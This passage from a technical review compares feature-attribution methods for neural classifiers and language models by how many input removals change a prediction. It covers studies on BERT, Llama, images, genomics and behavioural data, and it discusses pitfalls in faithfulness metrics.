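Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey *Towards Transparent AI* that explanation methods built for older networks often don't carry over to transformer language models such as BERT, because they miss how attention and context shape each word's representation. Poolpol and colleagues got more encouraging results on breast MRI, where the two best rankings clearly beat a random order on a vision transformer with attention masking. One of these rankings combines attention with gradients, and the other, Grad-CAM, uses gradients of the network's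 internal features. So gradients can help on a transformer, but input gradients seem to be the wrong ones to use.

Neither text study by Chrysostomou and Aletras gives figures for DeepLIFT. The DeepLIFT-style method in *MambaLIFT* is for Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer. BERT is also far smaller than the language models most people use in 2026, so the fractions above are a reason for caution about gradients but do not provide an estimate for current models.

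### When the classifier changes along with the ranking

Chrysostomou and Aletras found a way to lower the fraction to a flip sharply, but it involves a new classifier. In the attention study, they gave every word in the vocabulary a score that doesn't depend on its context, and multiplied it into the attention layer:

text vector = sum over words of (attention weight × word score × vector of the word)

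The network learns the word scores during training. On the tweets about drug reactions, the fraction for the product ranking fell from 0.77 to 0.34. On the hospital records, the average count fell from 220 words to 44. The networks remained about as accurate.

Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that the explanations became more faithful. But the new network may also rely on fewer words. As with texts A and B in the discussion of margins, fewer words need to be zeroed at the same logit gap when the evidence is concentrated in a few strong words. If the word scores concentrate the evidence in this way, the fraction falls even when the ranking is no better.

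Two of their other results support this reading. In most cases, the new networks also needed fewer removals when inputs were ranked by single removal, gradient times input or integrated gradients, none of which uses the attention weights. Ranking by attention alone got slightly worse on the film review sentences, where the fraction rose from 0.45 to 0.49 and the share of texts flipped by removing the top word fell from 16.7% to 12.5%.

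*Enjoy the Salience* reports a similar gain from a different change. During training, Chrysostomou and Aletras penalised the network when its attention differed from keyword scores computed in advance. The fraction of inputs that had to be zeroed fell in 19 of 20 comparisons, for example from 0.25 to 0.14 for attention rankings on the clinical trial reports. The rankings may have become more faithful, or the classifier's predictions may have become easier to change. They report results for a random order only on the ordinary networks. Testing one on the networks trained with the penalty would help separate the two causes, because a random order can't become more faithful, so a drop in its fraction would mean the predictions had become easier to change.

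Shorter explanations may benefit someone who can retrain the model. But an analyst who uses the count to measure stability would have to treat the same drop, from 220 words to 44, as a loss of stability.

### Search against LIME and SHAP on behavioural data

A direct search doesn't need a good ranking, because it tests the effect of each removal as it goes. *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) compared SEDC, the best-first search described earlier, with two methods that work down a ranking. LIME-C ranks features with LIME and removes them in order until the class changes, and SHAP-C does the same with SHAP weights. Both used 5,000 altered copies of each input.

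The comparison covers 13 datasets: ten record behaviour, such as films watched or Facebook pages liked, and three contain texts. Each dataset had a linear and a nonlinear classifier, with neural networks as the nonlinear classifiers for behaviour and support vector machines for text. Ramon and colleagues accepted sets of up to 30 features and stopped SEDC after 50 rounds or at the first set it found.

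On the linear classifiers, SEDC explained 99.3% of predictions on average, LIME-C 98.6% and SHAP-C 97.3%. The medians for set size were also the same on 12 of the 13 datasets. As SEDC is exact for these models, the two sampled rankings were usually close to the minimum. The nonlinear classifiers separated the methods more. These five datasets show the main differences:

| Dataset | Features present | Explained by SEDC | Explained by LIME-C | Explained by SHAP-C | Median set size (SEDC, LIME-C, SHAP-C) |
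|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes | 85 | 70.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 4.5, 4, 4.4 |
| Dating site ratings | 227 | 77.3% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 2.5, 3, 3 |
| Films watched | 153 | 89.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 3, 3, 3 |
| Newsgroup posts | 63 | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Payment fraud | 14 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 1, 1, 1 |

The set sizes cover only predictions that all three methods explained, so they leave out SEDC's failures on the Facebook data. Ramon and colleagues trace those failures to inputs where removing any single feature left the score unchanged. SEDC then picks a feature at random, and a few bad picks can use up its 50 rounds. LIME and SHAP avoid this saturation problem by removing many features at once.

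SHAP-C failed on the fraud data for a different reason. For a quarter of the predictions, SHAP gave every feature a weight of zero, which left nothing to rank. Raising the number of altered copies from 5,000 to 7,000 solved the problem. Fraud is very rare in that dataset, and Ramon and colleagues suspect that unbalanced data need more copies in general, but they saw the failure on only one dataset.

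SEDC was usually the fastest. Its median time was below one second on every dataset, and LIME-C had a lower median only on the dating site's neural network (0.71 seconds against 0.84). But SEDC's times varied much more. For that network, a quarter of its searches took 3.5 seconds or longer, while LIME-C's upper quartile was 0.97 seconds. SEDC's search gets slower as the set of zeroed features grows, whereas LIME runs the classifier the same number of times for every input.

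*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, the 2019 preprint of this study, called LIME-C a favourable alternative to SEDC because of its good overall performance. In the published version, the conclusion is only that different search methods have different strengths. That seems right, since SEDC lost mainly because of a limit the researchers chose. They didn't test how many of its failures a limit of 500 rounds would have prevented.

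### Search on photographs

In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) adapted SEDC to images by removing segments, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. They compared it with LIME and SHAP on 100 photographs of cats, using a network with 1,001 classes, and ran each method ten times on each photograph. LIME and SHAP used 1,000 altered copies, and Vermeire and Martens kept as many of the top segments from each as SEDC had needed.

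| | SEDC | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 2.79 s | 26.13 s | 34.75 s |
| Standard deviation of time | 4.64 s | 0.92 s | 1.83 s |
| Overlap between repeated runs | 100% | 68.25% | 59.99% |
| Explanations that change the class | 100% | 48.70% | 61.90% |

The last row favours SEDC by design, because SEDC stops only when the class changes, while LIME and SHAP had to use the same number of segments. Many of their explanations might have changed the class with one or two more segments. Still, about half of LIME's explanations and 38% of SHAP's failed with a number of segments that was enough for SEDC.

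The overlap figures matter for removal counts because LIME and SHAP draw their altered copies at random. If the top segments differ between runs, the count can differ too, even for the same photograph and network. An analyst who uses either method should repeat it and report the spread in counts. SEDC, gradients and DeepLIFT with a fixed reference give the same ranking or set every time.

The methods take different amounts of time because they run the classifier a different number of times, and search needs fewer runs when the input has few features. One photograph of a chihuahua had 37 segments, and SEDC changed the predicted class by removing two near the nose, which takes at least 37 + 36 = 73 runs. Even if the search had to remove all 37 segments, it would take only 703 runs without backtracking, fewer than the 1,000 that LIME and SHAP always use.

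The search can also target a specific class. Vermeire and Martens took 2,121 misclassified photographs and searched for segments whose removal would change the prediction to the correct class. They found such segments for 86% of the photographs, within 15 seconds each. In many of the failures, both the predicted and the assigned label were arguably right, as with a photograph of a desk with a computer mouse on it.

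### Two biological benchmarks that don't count flips

Recent comparisons in biology include DeepLIFT but don't measure the effect of removing inputs. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained neural networks to predict people's height from more than half a million genetic variants. They added 400 artificial variants with known links to height and counted how many each method ranked in its top 1%. They also trained a network on real variants mixed with meaningless decoys, and used the decoys to estimate how many of the top variants were genuine. Finally, they compared the scores across ten separately trained networks.

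| Method | Dominant variants found | Recessive variants found | Estimated precision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 99% | 15% | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeepLIFT | 39% | 1% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 39% | 1% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 99% | 24% | 0.85 | 0.64 |

SmoothGrad averages the scores over many noisy copies of the input. It improved DeepLIFT enough that it performed almost as well as the plain gradient, and it improved integrated gradients as much as it improved DeepLIFT.

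DeepLIFT probably did poorly without noise because Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype at each position as the reference, and only 10% to 14% of people carried the artificial dominant variants. Anyone without a given variant matched the reference there, so DeepLIFT gave them a score of exactly zero for it. The plain gradient doesn't depend on the distance from the reference, so it can give everyone a nonzero score. Adding noise moves each input away from the reference, which would let DeepLIFT do the same.

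Those zeros are correct, though, for a removal test that also replaces removed variants with the most common genotype. A plain gradient could rank such variants at the top and waste removals on them. The benchmark is good evidence about finding variants that matter across a population, but the gradient's better result there doesn't mean it would change one person's prediction with fewer removals. The recall and precision figures also come from one trained network each.

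In *Evaluation of deep learning-based feature selection for single-cell RNA sequencing data analysis*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used rankings to choose genes that distinguish cell types. They trained a new, simple classifier on the top 5, 10 or 20 genes and measured how well it recognised each type. DeepLIFT, single removal and two other backpropagation methods were among the best of the 12 methods tested, and they selected largely the same genes. LIME's scores were much less reproducible when the researchers drew new samples of cells.

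This measures how useful the genes are rather than how much the original network relied on them. Still, the overlap suggests that removing each gene in turn adds little to what DeepLIFT finds with one backward pass, at least for lists of the 500 or 1,000 most important genes.

### What the extra computation buys

The amount of computation needed to find how many inputs must be zeroed depends mostly on how the inputs are ranked. Suppose a tissue sample has 2,500 inputs and its predicted class changes after 15 are zeroed, whichever ranking method is used. The total numbers of forward and backward passes are roughly as follows.

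| Method | Passes through the network |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 17 |
| DeepLIFT | 18 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points | 115 |
| Single removal | 2,515 |
| LIME with 5,000 copies | 5,015 |
| Best-first search without backtracking | 37,400 |

Search takes about 2,000 times as many passes as DeepLIFT, but it can still be practical. For the 2,215 tissue samples of Fiosina and colleagues, it would take about 83 million passes, or 2.3 hours at 10,000 passes per second. The same search would be impractical for a large language model processing long documents.

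Gradient times input is a reasonable first choice for shallow networks and word-count inputs. The analyst can check it on a few dozen examples by comparing how many inputs must be zeroed under its ranking and under that of integrated gradients. If the numbers agree, saturation is probably rare and the faster method is enough. On transformers, input-gradient rankings should be compared with a random order before anyone relies on them, and rankings that use attention are also worth testing.

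DeepLIFT takes almost the same compute as a gradient and handles saturation better, so it suits networks with thousands of numerical inputs. The evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The digit experiment measured the logit gap after a fixed number of erasures, and the biological benchmarks measured the choice of variants and genes, so none of them shows that DeepLIFT changes the prediction with fewer removals. Where both are available, an analyst should try RevealCancel and Rescale and keep the lower count for each input.

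Search is most useful when the exact size of the set matters, as it does for an explanation that someone will read or a claim about stability. Ramon and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by using a ranking to decide which features to try first in the search. For the tissue sample, the analyst could rank all 2,500 inputs with DeepLIFT and search only among the top 50. Reaching a set of 15 would then take 645 runs instead of 37,400. The search would miss any smaller set that includes a feature ranked below 50, so it is worth repeating with the top 50 from another ranking.

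## When a smaller count is not a better explanation

A feature ranking can leave out much of what the classifier relied on, even if removing only a few of its top features changes the prediction. The number of removals needed also depends on the classifier and on how the analyst removes features. Even so, researchers who compare rankings usually call the one that needs the fewest removals the most faithful.

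### A stable class or a poor ranking

Suppose it takes 40 removals on average to change the classifier's prediction for gland samples when DeepLIFT ranks the features. Either the prediction is hard to change, or DeepLIFT ranked the important features too low. The count alone doesn't show which, so an analyst has to assume that the ranking is good to measure stability with it, or assume something about the classifier's stability to grade DeepLIFT.

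A second ranking of the same samples helps to separate the two explanations. These numbers are invented:

| Class | Average count, DeepLIFT | Average count, second ranking | Average of each sample's lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Gland | 40 | 9 | 8 |
| Blood | 12 | 30 | 11 |

With DeepLIFT alone, brain and gland look equally stable. The second ranking shows that gland is fragile and that DeepLIFT ranked its features badly. For brain, the two rankings agree, which is evidence that the class is stable, but not proof, because both rankings may miss the same features. For example, gradients and single removal both miss duplicated evidence. The second ranking should therefore use a different principle from the first.

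Real differences can matter this much too. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) tested seven rankings on one classifier of film-review sentences, which average 19 words.

| Ranking | Words deleted before the class changed | Sentences changed by deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| LIME | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| SHAP | 36.1% | 23.0% |
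| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Single removal | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Gradient | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| Random | 72.3% | 3.4% |

An analyst with only the gradient ranking would report that changing a prediction takes more than half the sentence. The search ranking needed only a quarter, for the same classifier and sentences. (The gradient ranking used the size of each gradient without its sign, so it couldn't separate words that support the prediction from words that oppose it.)

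### Tests that resemble the method they favour

Single removal has the best result in the last column, and Zhou and Shah prove that it must. Its top-ranked word is the one whose deletion lowers the predicted class's probability most. With two classes, if there is a word whose deletion alone changes the prediction, deleting the top-ranked word also changes it. The top-word test therefore measures how well a ranking agrees with single removal about which word to rank first.

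Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, extend this objection to all removal tests. Removing features and recording the change is itself an attribution method, so a good result may only show that two such methods agree. They compared single removal with two other methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Marg averages over replacement words that BERT proposes, and HEDGE scores a phrase after replacing the rest of the sentence with padding tokens. Higher scores are better.

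| Method | Test deletes words | Test substitutes words proposed by BERT | Test pads the unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it, much as Picard and colleagues proved for linear models. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank methods, which seems too strong. Someone who wants to know which words to delete to change a decision has good reason to choose the method that scores best on the deletion test, but it is a mistake to present that method as the most faithful in general.

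### Classifiers with a planted cause

Zhou and Shah also tested the rankings on classifiers trained on texts with planted words. They gave the training texts random labels, then added words that matched the new labels, so a classifier could do well only by using those words. For a text with five planted words, for example, they measured what share of them appeared in a ranking's top five.

When single words such as "terrible" or "excellent" were planted, search, LIME and single removal found all of them. When whole sentences were planted for both classes, the gradient found 70% of the words and search found 67%. In a third version, where small words such as "a" or "the" indicated the label, the gradient found 50% and single removal found 40%, even though the gradient had needed far more deletions to change predictions in the earlier test.

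One likely reason is that a low count doesn't require a complete list. If the planted sentence is "A total waste of time", deleting "waste" may be enough to change the prediction, so putting "total" and "time" near the top doesn't lower the count. However, the classifier might use only "waste", in which case ranking the other words low is correct. The planted-word tests also used newly trained classifiers, so the comparison with the earlier counts is loose.

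A search might also get low counts by exploiting oddities in how the classifier handles half-deleted sentences. To test this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to each ranking, which swapped many words. The search ranking's count rose slightly faster than the other rankings' counts but remained the lowest, so this kind of overfitting seems to be minor.

### Real explanations against random ones

An explanation can be the best by one reasonable measure and the worst by another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the example "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four rankings of the sentence's words, LIME's was the best by the share of words removed before the class changed and the worst by sufficiency. Sufficiency is the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the top-ranked words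 remain, so lower is better.

Chan and colleagues compared the measures by pairing explanations from real methods with random scores for the same text. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, and counted how often each measure gave the real explanation the better score. They also counted how many classifier runs each measure needed.

| Measure | Real explanation scored better, BERT | Real explanation scored better, convolutional network | Average runs per explanation |
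|---|---|---|---|
| Class changes when the top word is removed | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did better than the share of words removed and took about an eighth as many model runs. The gap was larger on long film reviews, where they took 5 runs and the share of words removed took 78.7.

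Removing one word rarely changes the class, so most pairs in the top-word test tie, and a tie doesn't count as a success. The 8.1% therefore doesn't mean that the test usually favours random scores. Two rankings can also tie on the share of words removed, for instance when neither ever changes the class. Chan and colleagues add that a change is less likely when the classifier assigns the original class to an empty text, however good the ranking is.

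These results matter most for judging a single explanation. A measure that picks the real explanation in 68% of cases can still separate two methods clearly when an analyst averages its scores over 1,000 texts. The experiment also doesn't test how well each measure separates two real methods, which is the purpose of most comparisons. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the approach to explanations in ordinary language and uses edited models to create the comparisons.

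### Comparing counts across models

Even a perfect ranking of the inputs gets different scores on different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with four small models that each take four yes-or-no inputs and output 1.0 when every input is 1. The comprehensiveness score is the average fall in output over all four removals. The last column lists the possible numbers of removals needed to change the predicted class, assuming it changes once the output drops below 0.5.

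| Model | Output | Possible comprehensiveness | Possible removal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 0.7·(x1 or x2) + 0.3·(x3 or x4) | 0.325 to 0.60 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 0.7·(x1 and x2) + 0.3·(x3 and x4) | 0.65 to 0.925 | 1 to 3 |

A count of 2 is the best possible result for model 1 but only a middling one for model 4. Edin and colleagues correct comprehensiveness by placing each score within its possible range:

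normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For a count, where lower is better, the equivalent is

normalised count = (highest possible − count) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Suppose a ranking averages 2 removals on model 1 and 1.8 on model 4. Model 4 does better on raw counts, but the normalised counts are 1.0 for model 1 and 0.6 for model 4, which reverses the order.

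The ranges also differ between real classifiers. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal on short Yelp reviews. The highest comprehensiveness any order reached was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

They then compared raw and normalised results for eight attribution methods, including DeepLIFT, on five sets of longer texts. Within one model, normalising barely changed the order of the methods, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. The order of the models changed more than the order of the methods in nine of ten comparisons, and the rank correlation for comprehensiveness on news topics was only 0.25.

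Edin and colleagues suspect that counts have the same problem, because a model that relies on fewer features needs fewer removals to change its prediction. They did not test this. They list eleven published studies that compare unnormalised scores across models. One is *Enjoy the Salience*, in which Chrysostomou and Aletras changed how models were trained and reported more faithful explanations.

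Normalising takes a lot of computation for long inputs. The approximate method takes about B·N² runs, where N is the number of features and B is the number of partial orders that the search keeps at each step. B = 5 was enough for most of the datasets, but the news topics needed B = 1,000. For a tissue sample with 2,500 features, even B = 5 means about 31 million runs.

### Language models that generate text

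Most of these comparisons use classifiers much smaller than current language models. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, studied Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which write text one token at a time. They examined an existing test that keeps each input word with a probability equal to its attribution score and zeroes the others. If the test keeps the important words, the output should stay close to the original.

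The flaw is that a method with high scores throughout keeps more words, and more words usually preserve the output better. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 keep 60% of the words on average, while their squares, 0.64 and 0.16, keep 40%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results. The order of the methods changed completely on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama:

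| Ranking | Words kept in the original test | Original score | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores fell from second place to last, and attention rose from fifth to first. The two score columns use different scales, so only the order is comparable. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing is a form of single removal that acts on the words' internal representations.

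A removal count doesn't have this flaw because it depends only on the order of the features, and raising scores to a power doesn't change that order. But a similar problem arises if one method's units are longer than another's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also scores changes in prediction, removes the same number of distinct tokens for every method and matches its random baseline to the average.

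Huang and Chan also ran a test much closer to a removal count. They deleted tokens in ranked order, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. They scored changed answers instead of drops in probability to make the comparison more robust. They note that value zeroing should, in theory, do best on drops in probability, which it measures, and that scoring changed answers may weaken this advantage. The table gives the average over all steps, where higher is better.

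| Ranking | Film reviews, Llama | Yes-or-no questions, Llama | Average of three tasks, Llama | Average of three tasks, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.276 | 0.302 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.215 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.271 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.296 | 0.266 | 0.261 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.285 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.238 |

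No method did best throughout. DeepLIFT did best on the yes-or-no questions with Llama but was well behind attention on the film reviews, where integrated gradients did worse than random. The differences in the share of tokens removed are also small. If answers never change back, an average of 0.286 means that an answer changed after about 71% of the tokens were removed, compared with about 77% in random order.

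Grad-ELLM had the best average on the equal-shares version of comprehensiveness for both models. But Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses by trying several settings and keeping the one that scored best on the same kind of test. The other methods mostly ran with default settings, so tuning may explain part of the lead. Even with equal shares, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness of all on short review sentences with Mistral.

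### When the most salient words are the wrong ones to edit

If a ranking identifies the words behind a decision, editing those words should be a good way to change the decision. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, tested a related idea with iFlip, a system in which a language model rewrites a text to change a BERT classifier's prediction. After each failed attempt, the model receives a list of the most important words, the classifier's confidence or a written critique.

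Rewrites based on lists of important words generally changed fewer predictions than those based on the other kinds of feedback. In one task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rewrote the second sentence, rewrites based on written critiques changed 75.4% of predictions, while those based on word lists from four attribution methods changed between 54.2% and 61.0%. In a separate check, the smaller OLMo2 rewrote the first sentence, and rewrites based on a list of random words changed 67.2% of predictions, more than those based on any of the four real lists.

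The answer in this task depends on how the two sentences relate, so changing it may require introducing a contradiction rather than editing the most salient word. But the language model often ignored the list and rephrased the whole sentence, so the experiment is weak evidence about removing words. Averaged over the tasks, giving the model a list of the most important words still changed 1.09% more predictions than giving it a list of the least important ones, with 11% fewer edits.

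### What the count has in its favour

A removal count needs no human labels. Some researchers instead check whether an explanation highlights the words that people consider important, but a classifier may not reason as people do. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer 64% of the time. A person would mark the question as essential, so an explanation that matched human judgement would often misdescribe this model.

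The count is also easy to understand. Someone with no technical background can follow "The system stopped flagging the page after we deleted these six words," while a comprehensiveness score of 0.25 means little unless the reader knows the range of scores possible for that model.

Finally, the count depends on whether the decision changes. A fall in the probability of rejection from 0.99 to 0.70 may matter to a researcher, but the applicant still doesn't get the loan. A small set of inputs whose removal changes the prediction is useful for explaining that one decision, even if a poor ranking produced it, because anyone can check that the prediction changes. But the same result doesn't show that one method explains the classifier better than another.

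### What to ask of a ranking of methods

The right measure depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common measure can each reverse another's ranking of explanations. They argue that researchers should justify their choice of measure by how the explanation will be used, and discuss the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit.

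Suppose an applicant's risk score is 1.0 above the limit for approval. Replacing the applicant's debts with those of a typical approved customer lowers the score by 1.4, and replacing the missed payments lowers it by 1.1. The removal count is 1, so a notice that lists only the debts is as short as possible. But replacing the missed payments would also have been enough, and the rules forbid lenders to leave out a principal reason, so a notice that lists both is probably the better explanation.

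Before accepting that one method is better than another, a reader should ask for the following.

1. **The intended use.** A low count supports a claim about which removals change a decision. It doesn't show that the list is complete or that the listed features would be enough on their own.
2. **Equal conditions.** Every method should face the same classifier, inputs and removal value, and remove the same amount at each step.
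3. **A test that doesn't resemble the winner.** If single removal wins a deletion test, the reader should also see how it does with another removal value or on a classifier with a planted cause.
4. **A scale.** The results should include a random order and, on at least a sample of inputs, a search. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, SHAP's 36.1% is about three quarters of the way from random (72.3%) to search (25.2%), which is more informative than the percentage alone.
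5. **The unresolved cases and ties.** The researchers should report how many inputs never changed class and how they counted them. Two methods can have similar averages simply because neither changed most of the predictions.
6. **Separate tuning.** Researchers who adjust their own method should do so on different inputs from those in the final comparison, and give its rivals the same chance.
7. **Normalised results for claims about models.** A lower raw count may only mean that one model relies on fewer features.
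8. **Differences on individual inputs.** A method that wins by two removals on nearly every input has a stronger claim than one that wins by 200 on a single input and loses on the rest.
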